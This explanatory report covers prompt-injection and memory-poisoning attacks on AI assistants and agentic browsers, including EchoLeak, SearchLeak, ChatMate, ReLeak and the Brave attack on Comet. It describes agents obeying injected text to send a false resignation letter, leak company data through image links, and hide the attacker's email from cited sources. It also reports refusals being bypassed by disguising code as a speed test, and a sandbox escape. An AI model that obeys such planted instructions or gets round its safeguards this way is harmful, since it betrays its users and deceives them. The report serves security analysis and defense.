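An agent that can send email on a user's behalf can send false messages to their employer, customers or family. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from the company's own testing. An attacker emails the user an injected instruction. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working in the inbox, the agent opens the attacker's email and follows the instruction, sending the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

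The executive would have little reason to doubt such a letter. It comes from the employee's real account, so checks for forged senders would not flag it. The employee may not learn of it until someone replies.

OpenAI found this attack using a language model that it had trained to write injections by rewarding successful ones. The model could test a draft email on a simulation of the agent and use the agent's reasoning to revise it. Outside attackers cannot see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage in finding attacks first. OpenAI then trained Atlas's agent against the attacks it had found. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, says that the updated agent detected the injected email and did not send the letter. This is good evidence that the update stopped this attack, but weaker evidence that it stops attacks OpenAI did not find.

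A resignation letter is easy to recognize as wrong once someone sees it. An attacker who wanted money could make a smaller change, such as replacing the account number in an otherwise correct invoice. The user might read that message and still approve it, because it would contain everything they remembered asking for.

### Planting a memory

Unlike a false summary, which misleads someone once, a false memory can affect an assistant's answers for months. Microsoft explains that the assistant treats a planted instruction as one of the user's own preferences, so the instruction can keep shaping answers after the user has forgotten the page it came from.

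Ordinary businesses already try to plant such memories. Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found that 31 companies had used 50 different prompts to try to place promotions in an assistant's memory. Most of the prompts were instructions to remember a company as a trusted or authoritative source, and the most aggressive included whole passages of advertising copy. The companies worked in fields such as finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Free software that generates the buttons makes the technique easy to copy.

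Microsoft's count of attempts shows that many companies want to influence assistants this way, but not how often they succeeded or how many purchases or medical decisions they have changed. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviors. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a planted memory is invented.

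A promotional link needs the assistant to accept an instruction in a prompt. LayerX, a company that sells browser security, described an attack on ChatGPT that writes to memory by another route, which became known as "Tainted Memories". It uses cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in:

1. The user is logged in to ChatGPT, so the browser holds a cookie or token for the account.
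2. The user clicks a link to a malicious page.
3. The page makes the browser send a request to ChatGPT. The browser attaches the user's credentials, so ChatGPT's servers treat the request as the user's.
4. The request writes hidden instructions into the account's memory.
5. When the user next asks ChatGPT for something, the instructions become part of the model's input.

The same-origin policy alone does not stop a page from sending requests to another site, so websites need separate defenses against forged requests. An assistant's memory is tied to the account, not one browser, so instructions planted on a home computer can also affect chats at work.

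In LayerX's demonstration, a user asked ChatGPT to write a program, and the planted memory led it to include a line that fetched code from the attacker's server. The attacker's code would run only when the user ran the program, which is more limited than LayerX's claim that the attack can "execute remote code". LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details, so outsiders cannot repeat the test from its published account.

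### A false memory without an instruction

A web page can corrupt an assistant's memory by stating something untrue. Roesner and Kohlbrenner noticed this possibility while testing whether agentic browsers mix information from different websites. Their test pages included short statements by a fictional person, such as "My name is Alice. I like cats." Near the end of the experiments, they asked Comet which animals Alice liked. Its answer listed sheep, pigs, cows, fish, cats, horses and koalas, and cited past conversations and visited pages as the sources.

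The researchers then considered what would have happened if one of those pages had been malicious. Suppose a page on an unrelated website falsely states that Alice likes monkeys, and the user asks the agent to summarize it. The agent summarizes the page accurately, and the product saves the exchange. When the user later asks which animals Alice likes, the product gives the model the saved exchange, and the model adds monkeys to the list.

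The page in this example contains no hostile instructions, so a detector that looks for commands finds nothing, and a model trained to obey only its user can still give the wrong answer. The error occurs when the agent separates a stranger's statement from the page where the stranger made it, then treats it as a fact about Alice.

A bank's phone number would be a more profitable target. Roesner and Kohlbrenner imagine a user who visits a phishing site that imitates their bank and lists a false number. The agent might recognize the site as fake and warn the user, but the false number would remain in the chat history. If the user later asked for the bank's number, the agent might find the false one there, under the bank's name, and repeat it without the warning. The user would then call the criminal, believing they were calling the bank.

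The researchers did not run either attack, but they observed that Atlas, Gemini in Chrome and Comet could combine information from different sites in chat history, at least some of the time. They also saw Atlas mix up which facts came from which page. In one test, they asked it to summarize two tabs and label each, and it sometimes answered with information from pages visited earlier. These observations make the bank example plausible, but they do not show how often a planted number would reach the user.

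### Ordinary mistakes and deliberate changes

Atlas's confusion between pages was an ordinary model error, since nobody was attacking it. Summaries can also omit content because of how a product works. In the same tests, Brave's assistant, Copilot in Edge, Firefox's AI mode and Atlas outside its agent mode did not appear to receive the contents of frames embedded in a page. If a shop displays its refund terms in such a frame, these assistants may leave them out of their summaries. When asked directly, Copilot replied that nothing suggested the page had any frames.

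A reader cannot easily tell these failures from an attack, because a wrong phone number looks the same either way. The difference matters for security because an attacker chooses the victim, the false sentence and the moment, while ordinary errors occur where the model is weak. An assistant that summarizes 999 of 1,000 emails correctly may be accurate enough for most office work, but that accuracy does not protect the recipient of the remaining email if a criminal wrote it to trigger a false warning.

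The evidence on whether users notice such changes is mostly indirect. Permiso argues that people have learned to distrust emails but not the panel in which Copilot summarizes them. This is plausible, but Permiso offers no measurements to support it. Cohen states that users rate the trustworthiness of AI summaries at 7.2 out of 10, against 4.1 for raw web content, but the paper's introduction cites no survey for these figures.

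Research on older software is stronger, but it covers warnings and permission prompts rather than altered text. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite studies from 2007 to 2010 which found that people do not reliably notice or act on security warnings, and that frequent permission prompts wear down their attention. An altered summary should be even harder to catch, since it usually comes with no warning. Even when an assistant does give one, it can be easy to miss. In the Tainted Memories demonstration, ChatGPT's warning about the suspicious program was a side note within a block of text.

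### Checking a summary against its source

Showing the original beside the summary lets a careful reader catch a missing condition or a changed figure. It helps less with the hidden Gemini instruction, because the original email looks harmless. Even a reader who noticed that nothing in the email matched the warning might as easily assume that Google had added it as conclude that it was false. Comparing the texts also uses up much of the time that the summary saved.

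Figueroa proposes that the product do more of the checking. It could strip invisible text before the model receives an email, and clearly mark which words the AI wrote and which came from the source. It could also let the user ask why a line appeared in the summary and see the hidden text that produced it. A filter could also flag phone numbers, links and urgent security language in the output.

Stripping invisible text is the most dependable of these measures, because ordinary code can do it before the text reaches the model. However, this step cannremove a hostile instruction written in visible text. The output filter might catch a false password warning but would miss a summary that left out a deadline.

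Seeing the prompt can also help users. The version of Firefox's assistant that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested displayed the full prompt it generated when the user clicked "Summarize page". A similar display would show users the extra sentence behind a "Summarize with AI" button before the assistant acted on it, provided the assistant waited for their approval.

### Checking a message before it leaves

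OpenAI says its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email, and it advises users to review these requests carefully. OpenAI does not mention a confirmation in its written account of the resignation letter. If the user had seen the text and the chief executive's address before the letter went out, they would almost certainly have stopped it.

The preview has to show the exact text and recipients that the software will send. A description written by the model is not enough, since a misled model could describe a resignation letter as an out-of-office reply. The preview also has to appear somewhere an attacker cannot alter. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) describes a flaw, found by LayerX, that would have let any other extension, even one without special permissions, inject instructions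 into Anthropic's browser agent. Attackers could also manipulate the assistant's interface and erase evidence of their actions, so a preview inside that interface would have given users false reassurance.

A trustworthy preview still depends on the user's attention. It works well against a message that is entirely wrong but less well against one with a single changed digit, especially if the user approves dozens of messages a day. Software could help by highlighting recipients, account numbers and amounts that did not appear in the user's request.

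### Tracing and deleting memories

Roesner and Kohlbrenner call for agentic browsers to reliably record where all their information came from, known as its provenance. In the bank example, the record would attach the counterfeit site's address to the phone number. The browser could then refuse to use the number unless the address matched the bank's, or at least show the address with the answer. Of the common proposals, only this one deals directly with the Alice problem, where the text contains no instruction to detect.

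A record of where a memory came from is useful only if it shows the right source. A promotional link puts its text in the user's prompt, so a simple log would list the user as the memory's author. A forged request to ChatGPT would also appear to come from the user. The log would need to show that an outside link filled in the prompt or that another website triggered the request.

Many assistants let users view and delete stored memories. Microsoft 365 Copilot lists them under "Saved memories", several levels down in the settings, where users can also turn the feature off. Microsoft recommends deleting any entry the user does not remember creating and clearing the memory periodically after clicking suspicious links. It concedes that users may not realize anything is wrong or know how to check.

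Deletion helps only if the user can find the false information. "Remember this company as a trusted source" stands out in a short list of saved facts, but a bank's false phone number looks like something worth keeping. If the product also draws on past chats, the number may not appear in the list, and the user would have to find and delete the old conversation. Microsoft provides searches that employers can use to check email and Teams messages for links to assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". Employers can then see who received or clicked such a link, but they still have to inspect each person's assistant to learn whether it stored anything.

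## How can one unread email make an office assistant leak private data?

In Figueroa's attack on Gemini, the recipient had to ask for a summary of the attacker's email. Researchers have since used an email that nobody opened to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak company data. The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question. This is a zero-click attack, meaning one that needs no click or other mistake by the victim.

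Copilot is a useful example because researchers have broken its security and Microsoft has fixed it several times since 2025. All the attacks described here were demonstrations by security companies.

### How EchoLeak got in

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found the first of these attacks, EchoLeak, in January 2025. It reported the flaw to Microsoft and published the details in June, after it was fixed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

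Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text to the mailbox it searches. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how Aim Labs exploited this.

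Microsoft screens incoming text with a classifier, a program trained to detect prompt injection before it reaches the model. Aim Labs got past it by writing the email's instructions as if they were for the recipient, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Office mail often contains instructions to people, so the email looked normal. The text did not need to be hidden, because the attack worked without anyone reading the message.

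Copilot then had to retrieve the email in one of its searches. Such search systems often convert each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieve the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A short email about one subject would appear only when the employee asked about that subject. An attacker can improve the odds by sending many emails, or one long email that the system will split into chunks, each with its own embedding.

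Aim Labs chose the long email. It first considered adding random characters to copies of the same text. A language model can still read the altered copies, but their embeddings differ. In a test with an OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell to as little as 0.7, where 1 means that their embeddings point in the same direction. That was lower than the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science".

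But Microsoft has not disclosed which embedding model Copilot uses, so the team could not calculate which alterations would work. Instead, it used a simpler method, repeating the instructions under headings for topics that employees were likely to ask about, such as onboarding, leave of absence and common HR questions. Copilot then retrieved the email when asked about various topics, though Ravia does not report how often it did so.

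### How the data got out

Once Copilot retrieved the email, the model's input contained a stranger's text alongside the company's documents. The sender had written instructions for the reader to take the most sensitive item from the surrounding material and add it to the end of a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organization directed the model to data from inside it. It is also an example of the confused deputy problem, because the sender used Copilot's access to reach company files that the sender had no right to open.

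Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that the chat window turns into headings, links and images. An image can leak data without a click, because the browser loads it automatically and the image's address can contain stolen text.

Microsoft had two defenses against this. One was a filter in Copilot that removed links and images pointing to outside addresses. But Markdown also allows the address to go on a separate line, and the filter missed that form, so the attacker's image stayed in the answer.

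The other defense was a content security policy, a list of the servers from which the browser may load a page's images. The list left out the attacker's server but had nearly thirty entries, including Teams and SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites and shared files. Aim Labs found a SharePoint feature that would fetch content from any address it received, but the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A similar feature in Teams didn't require this. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request and the stolen data on to the attacker.

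The attacker could also hide the email's part in the attack. The attacker wrote in the email that, for compliance reasons, the "recipient" should never refer to it, and Copilot left the email out of its cited sources.

An attacker using EchoLeak could take anything in the model's input, including the chat history, whatever Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's name. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, counts it as another case of the lethal trifecta. It was new in that the victim did not have to point the assistant at the attacker's text.

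### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

In June 2026, Varonis Threat Labs disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), an attack that started with a link instead of an email and targeted Copilot's search tool for businesses. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports that one click could expose emails, meeting details, private company files and one-time login codes. An attacker who already had an employee's password could use such a code to get into another account.

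The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* lists the three flaws that Varonis combined:

1. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address but contained extra text, which Copilot treated as the user's prompt.
2. Copilot's interface had a sanitizer, a filter that removes dangerous content from answers. It contained a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, so content could take effect before the filter had removed it.
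3. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, could be made to send a request to the attacker's server.

The third flaw uses the EchoLeak trick with a different Microsoft service, Bing, which was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025.

SearchLeak also gave the attacker more choice over what data to take, because the attacker wrote the search. EchoLeak could take only what Copilot had gathered for the employee's own question or already had in the conversation.

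Varonis rated the flaw critical, but Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, or medium, because the victim had to click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 on the basis that no user interaction was needed. Microsoft is right about the click, since Varonis's own account includes one. But careful employees have learned to trust links to real Microsoft addresses.

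### ChatMate: a live channel into the victim's chat

An attacker using EchoLeak had to write every instruction in advance, without knowing what Copilot would find. ChatMate, which the security company Rubrik published in August 2026, let the attacker read Copilot's full answer and then decide what to ask next. Lahav (2026) calls this "remote prompt execution" in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*.

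The attack begins when a user asks Copilot about a malicious document. To analyze a spreadsheet or produce a PDF, Copilot writes a short program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no internet connection. A safety layer makes Copilot refuse code that appears to inspect the sandbox, such as a command that lists running programs.

Lahav got around this refusal by compressing the forbidden code, presenting it as test data and asking Copilot to measure how quickly it could decompress the data. The request looked like a harmless speed test, but Copilot ran the code while carrying it out. In rare cases, Copilot decompressed the data without running it, identified the code and refused.

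Lahav gained full administrator rights inside the sandbox, then escaped to the machine hosting it. From there, an attacker could open a channel to the victim's chat and read the victim's Microsoft 365 data one prompt at a time. The flaw, CVE-2026-32193, was rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

Varonis had already demonstrated a one-click attack on Copilot that was close to ChatMate, which Rubrik describes as the first documented attack of its kind. Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* describes how the first prompt in the Varonis attack told Copilot to fetch further instructions from the attacker's server. Each new instruction could depend on the previous answer, so the link didn't reveal what the attacker would take. Lahav acknowledges that the two attacks are closely related. Reprompt used Copilot's normal internet access, while ChatMate had to break out of an environment that was supposed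 to have none. ChatMate's operator was also a person typing questions.

### CoSnitch: an attack that uses memory

Varonis disclosed another attack, CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), in August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the researchers repeatedly questioned Copilot about itself, then combined malicious links with false entries in its memory to get past its safeguards and leak sensitive data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

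CoSnitch links data theft to planted memories, a technique that companies have also used to promote themselves. A defense that inspects each conversation separately may miss that a planted memory led to the leak.

### ReLeak: three more ways out

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), a sequel to EchoLeak. *ReLeak* presents three zero-click attacks on Copilot that all begin with an email but differ in how they send the data out.

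The first steps were nearly the same as in 2025. The email stayed in the mailbox until an employee's ordinary question led Copilot to retrieve it. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot did not carry out direct instructions but could still be tricked into following ones that resembled legitimate requests. Microsoft's injection classifier stopped none of the three attacks.

In one attack (CVE-2026-124115), Copilot put confidential information in an image's address, the browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the data to the attacker's server. The earlier SearchLeak attack used a similar route but needed a click (Antipov, 2026, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*).

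Another (CVE-2026-124132) used the files that Copilot creates. The email led Copilot to save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link whose address included confidential data. Microsoft's servers followed the link while processing the new file in the background. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. Neither closing the chat nor a browser rule about images would have helped, because the request came from Microsoft's servers.

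The remaining attack (CVE-2026-78501) sent data straight from the code sandbox to an outside server, even though Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave the sandbox. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and its score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. Rubrik's researchers had independently broken the same isolation by another method that summer. Custom agents that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but Cato has not confirmed that the flaw affected them.

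*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the repair date for each attack. Cato reported all three attacks between 29 July and 20 August, so the sandbox repair took between four and just over seven weeks, and the Bing repair took at least twelve.

| Attack | Entry point | User action needed | Data reachable | Way out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
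| EchoLeak | Email | An ordinary question to Copilot | Chat history and anything Copilot had retrieved | Image address, passed on by Teams | Before publication in June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft link containing a prompt | One click | Emails, login codes, meetings and files | Image address, passed on by Bing | By June 2026 |
| ChatMate | Document | A question about the document | Microsoft 365 data, one prompt at a time | Code that escaped the sandbox | Listed in Microsoft's update guide |
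| CoSnitch | Malicious link and false memories | Opening the link | Sensitive data held by Copilot | — | By August 2026 |
| ReLeak, image | Email | An ordinary question to Copilot | Data the user can open | Image address, passed on by Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, saved file | Email | An ordinary question to Copilot | Data the user can open | Link in a new file, followed by Microsoft's servers | 11 November 2026 |
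| ReLeak, code | Email | An ordinary question to Copilot | Data the user can open | Direct connection from the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |

### Why closing one way out left others

Each of Microsoft's defenses against leaks covered a particular route. The link filter checked for certain text patterns, and the list of approved image sources limited which servers the browser could contact. Neither controlled what an approved server did once the browser contacted it. Office software has many features that fetch content from outside addresses, such as link previews. Any such feature on an approved server can forward stolen data, so after the one in Teams was blocked, the one in Bing could still be used.

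The two Bing attacks suggest that a known way to leak data can be hard to block. Varonis published SearchLeak on 15 June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. Cato reported another attack that used Bing at least six weeks later. The two attacks may have used different Bing features, or Microsoft may have dealt with the prompt in the link or the faulty sanitizer without changing the part Bing played.

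Copilot also kept gaining abilities, such as saving files and running code. These give it several ways to send data out that an assistant that only displays text lacks, and the image rules do not cover them. Microsoft could remove these features, but customers pay for Copilot partly because it can turn a request into a finished spreadsheet.

Defenses can instead stop the attack earlier, when the stranger's email first influences the model. Microsoft's classifier tries to do this by checking whether a text looks like an attack. Ravia considers that inherently difficult, since the EchoLeak email could pass for instructions to a colleague. He proposes watching for the scope violation instead. An email from outside the company should not be able to direct the model to data from inside it, however innocent its wording. Information-flow control applies a similar idea with a rule that ordinary software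 can enforce, tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go.

### Why file permissions set the size of the loss

Copilot searches with the employee's own permissions, so it cannot give an attacker any file that the employee could not open. But the loss may be very large, because a person who has worked at a company for ten years may still have access to the files of every project they ever joined.

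If a manager once shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake, it might have done little harm for years, because an employee would have had to know that the file existed or come across it. Copilot makes the file easy to find. An attacker does not need its name either and can request the most sensitive information available, as in the EchoLeak email. Because every employee can open the spreadsheet, an attack on any one of them could expose it.

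The attacks differ in how close they come to the limit. EchoLeak took what was already in the model's input, so what the attacker got depended partly on the employee's question. If the employee asked about parental leave, the attacker might have got only the leave policy. SearchLeak let the attacker choose what to search for, and ChatMate let the attacker keep making requests.

ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, an advisory from Thailand's government computer emergency response team, recommends that administrators review who can open what in Microsoft 365. It also suggests looking for Copilot links with unusual text and for abnormal connections to Bing's image service. The permission review protects against more kinds of attack, because an attack that works through an employee's Copilot can't reach files that the employee can't open.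 The monitoring would catch something like SearchLeak but not a leak through a saved file.

According to Ravia, Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented EchoLeak. A permission review would not have stopped the attack either, but would have reduced the data the attacker could take.

It would not protect the employee's own mailbox, which the employee must be able to read and which may contain login codes, contracts and medical notes. It would also help least with people whose jobs require broad access. For example, a finance director's Copilot can reach the company's accounts because the director needs them.

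### Two readings of the repairs

Microsoft's response can be viewed favorably. It fixed EchoLeak before the details became public, and *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study of the attack, credits this coordination with preventing harm. Microsoft later fixed SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak on its own servers, so no company stayed exposed while waiting to install an update. With ordinary office software, that wait is often the most dangerous period.

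Nobody has reported a real theft by these methods. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. ThaiCERT knew of no active exploitation of SearchLeak, and Cato knew of no victims of ReLeak when it published. Microsoft's statement is the strongest evidence because Microsoft runs the servers that carried the data and can examine their records, though Ravia does not explain how Microsoft checked. The statements from ThaiCERT and Cato are weaker evidence because a victim might not notice such an attack. In EchoLeak, for example, the victim would have seen an ordinary answer that did not cite the attacker's email, and the browser would have contacted only Microsoft's servers.

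Cato's researchers draw a harsher conclusion from the same events, writing a year after EchoLeak that "too little progress has been made" (quoted by Faisal). Their best evidence is that similar emails got past Microsoft's classifier twice. The 2025 email got through because it read like normal office correspondence, and the 2026 emails were disguised as legitimate requests. Microsoft had changed its defenses in the meantime, but Copilot could still mistake a stranger's text for part of its task.

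Cato sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and Ravia's report ends by recommending Aim's products. That is a reason for caution about the words "too little", but there is less reason to doubt the flaws themselves, which Microsoft acknowledged by repairing them.

The two readings are compatible. Microsoft has reliably closed routes once someone reported them, though some repairs took months. But new routes have kept appearing, and customers have to rely on a friendly researcher finding each one before an attacker does.

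It is harder to tell whether Copilot has become more difficult to attack. Cato's researchers used AI agents to find the flaws. According to Antipov, the agents worked under the researchers' direction, writing test scenarios, studying Copilot's refusals and adjusting the next attempt. If Copilot refused thousands of attempts before one succeeded, its defenses may have improved a good deal since 2025, although an attacker with similar agents could also make thousands of attempts.

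## What happens to the separation between websites when one agent can read them all?

The attacks on Copilot could reach only what one employee's Microsoft account could open. An agentic browser may be logged in to a mailbox, a bank and several shops, and the same agent can work in all of them.

In August 2025, Brave, which makes a browser of its own, published an attack on Perplexity's Comet that moved data between three websites. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe how it begins with a Reddit comment. The attacker hides instructions in the comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user opens the discussion and clicks Comet's button for summarizing the page. The agent reads the hidden text and takes four steps:

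1. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address.
2. It enters that address on a Perplexity login page, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time code.
3. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
4. It posts the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker reads the reply and logs in to the user's Perplexity account. The user has done nothing except ask for a summary.

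The user was already logged in to Perplexity, so reaching the login page in step 2 required a workaround. The instructions gave Perplexity's address with an extra dot at the end. That address leads to the same service, but the browser treats it as a different host, so the existing login did not apply.

The same-origin policy did not stop the attack, because the agent opened Gmail as the user might have and then copied the one-time code to Reddit. Chaikin and Sahib call such protections "effectively useless" against this attack. The protections still work against ordinary scripts, but here the attacker needed only permission to comment on a public forum.

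Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first repair two days later, which Brave found incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. It then added a note that Perplexity's fix for this kind of attack was still incomplete. Brave was building a rival agent, which gave it a reason to stress Comet's faults, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw.

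### What seven products let their agents read and do

Brave had shown that one injected text worked on one product. Roesner and Kohlbrenner wanted to know what an agent could reach if an injection succeeded. In late January and early February 2026, they tested Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Comet. They tested Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which let it act on pages.

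The test pages were on two domains, and each page contained a different fact about the fictional Alice. In one test, the main page stated that Alice liked cats, and an embedded frame from the other domain stated that she liked horses. If the agent mentioned horses, it had read the frame. Other tests checked whether the agent could read a second tab, text typed into a box, or a password that the screen showed only as dots.

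The researchers also asked each agent to type into a page, first by giving it direct instructions and then by telling it to do whatever the page requested. Finally, they asked it to run code that the page did not already contain, written in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. They recorded a capability if they saw it at least once. When an agent failed or refused, they tried at least three times in fresh chats.

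| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads typed text | Reads masked passwords | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks | Runs new code in pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No | No | No |
| Atlas | No | Through chat memory | Yes | No | With permission | With permission | No |
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
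| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI mode | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No | No |

The vendors drew the boundary between websites in different places. Copilot in Edge read tabs from different sites without asking but did not read frames, even those from the same site as the page. Comet read frames from any site but read a second tab only if it came from the same site as the first. Every product could read pages as the logged-in user saw them, although Atlas's Agent Mode did so only after the user had switched it to a logged-in setting.

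Claude for Chrome had the most far-reaching capability. It was an extension with permission to work on every site, so it could run new JavaScript in a page, and even in a frame from another site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this the most dangerous power an agent might have, because such code can do anything the page's own code can do.

An attacker who wants to steal data needs an agent that can read several sites and act on a page. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could do both. Copilot in Edge could read several sites at once but could not type into any of them, so an attacker could not have used injected text to make it fill in a form.

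A "No" in the table may mean that the product never gives the model the content, or that the model has the content and declines to use it. The difference matters because a better-written injection might overcome a refusal but not a missing capability. The tests often could not show which was the case. In early trials, for example, Atlas outside Agent Mode sometimes included framed text in its summaries, but in the recorded tests it consistently left that text out.

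### A theft in six steps

Roesner and Kohlbrenner used these capabilities to design an attack:

1. The user visits a page that the attacker controls.
2. The page loads another site, such as a bank, in a frame.
3. The user asks the agent to summarize the page.
4. The agent reads the page and the frame, and follows an injected instruction to include the frame's contents in the summary.
5. The agent types the summary into a form on the attacker's page.
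6. The form submits itself and sends the summary to the attacker.

This attack worked on Atlas in Agent Mode, using the researchers' own test pages. The agent read a frame that the attacker's page could not read, then wrote the contents where that page could collect them.

Two web protections make this version of the attack hard to use against a real bank. A site can refuse to load inside another site's frame. Cookie restrictions can also keep the browser from sending the user's login to a framed site, in which case the frame shows only what a logged-out visitor would see. Roesner and Kohlbrenner therefore note that frames from other sites seldom contain secrets.

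They worry more about the reverse case, in which a malicious advertisement sits in a frame on a page that shows private information. Because the private page is the main page, it loads with the user's login, and neither rule prevents this. An instruction in the advertisement tells the agent to summarize the whole page and type the result into a form inside the advertisement. The researchers also tested this direction on Atlas, and it worked. A user could be exposed just by visiting an ordinary site that carries the malicious advertisement.

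If an agent can read several tabs at once, the same method could steal data from another tab. The attacker might also get text that the user had typed but not yet sent, including masked passwords in the two products that could read them. An agent could also act on the other site, for example by submitting a form there. In a test of Claude for Chrome, text in a frame led the agent to change the surrounding page, but only after the user had confirmed the action.

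Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the conditions for the theft, but the researchers did not get it to work on them. Their deliberately plain injection asked the agent to take any actions that the page specified, and all three refused. The researchers were studying how the products were built and did not search for stronger injections. Their results therefore show that the separation between websites depended on the model's refusal in these three products, but not how hard an attacker would have to work to overcome that refusal.

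The team gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's developers had not replied by publication. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. OpenAI had a point, since the researchers themselves describe their injection as simplified, but data did cross between sites in its product, and a more realistic injection would have used the same path.

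The paper ends by recommending that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In a guide for the public last updated in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner only advise caution. They describe Claude for Chrome as particularly risky because it can add code to pages, and Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure.

### Tracing the data from zone to zone

Trail of Bits, which had attacked several agentic browsers by January 2026, divides an agentic browser into trust zones and sorts attacks into four classes by how data moves between those zones. The attack on Comet used all four.

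| Class | What moves | In the attack on Comet |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted content enters the chat | The agent reads the Reddit comment |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Private data from a website enters the chat | The agent reads the email address and the one-time code |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Data from the chat changes something on a website or in the browser | The agent enters the address on the login page |
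| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Data from the chat leaves in an outside request | The agent posts the address and code on Reddit |

The six-step theft from a frame needs only INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT. Blocking any one of the three would stop it, but other attacks need fewer. Trail of Bits used INJECTION alone to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. An attacker who added REV_CTX_IN could fill the user's browsing history with illegal sites.

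CTX_OUT is difficult to block because almost any outside request can contain a message. In one attack, the agent took a name from a site where the user was logged in, put it in front of "wikipedia.org" and tried to open the resulting address. The page didn't exist, but the computer still had to look up the address, and someone watching unencrypted lookups on the network could read the name. In another, the agent searched Google for the stolen data together with a rare phrase. The attacker could then find the search in Google Search Console, which shows website owners which searches involve their pages.

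An agent can learn private information without opening a private account. Trail of Bits had an agent search for nearby restaurants, pick the city that appeared most often in the results, and open a link containing that city's name. Google had tailored the results to the user, so they revealed where the user was.

Trail of Bits does not name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. So outsiders cannot tell which browsers had these flaws or whether anyone has fixed them.

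### What stronger injections achieved

The Washington study left open how well the models' refusals would hold up. Wang and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with injections that looked like normal parts of a page, such as a note on how to handle a bug report.

In each run, the user first had the agent do a task involving private data on one site, such as an airline or pharmacy. The user then went to a second site and asked the agent to do something ordinary, such as post a comment. An injected instruction on the second site directed the agent to include the private data from the first. The team used imitation websites and counted a leak only if the agent wrote the exact data the attacker wanted.

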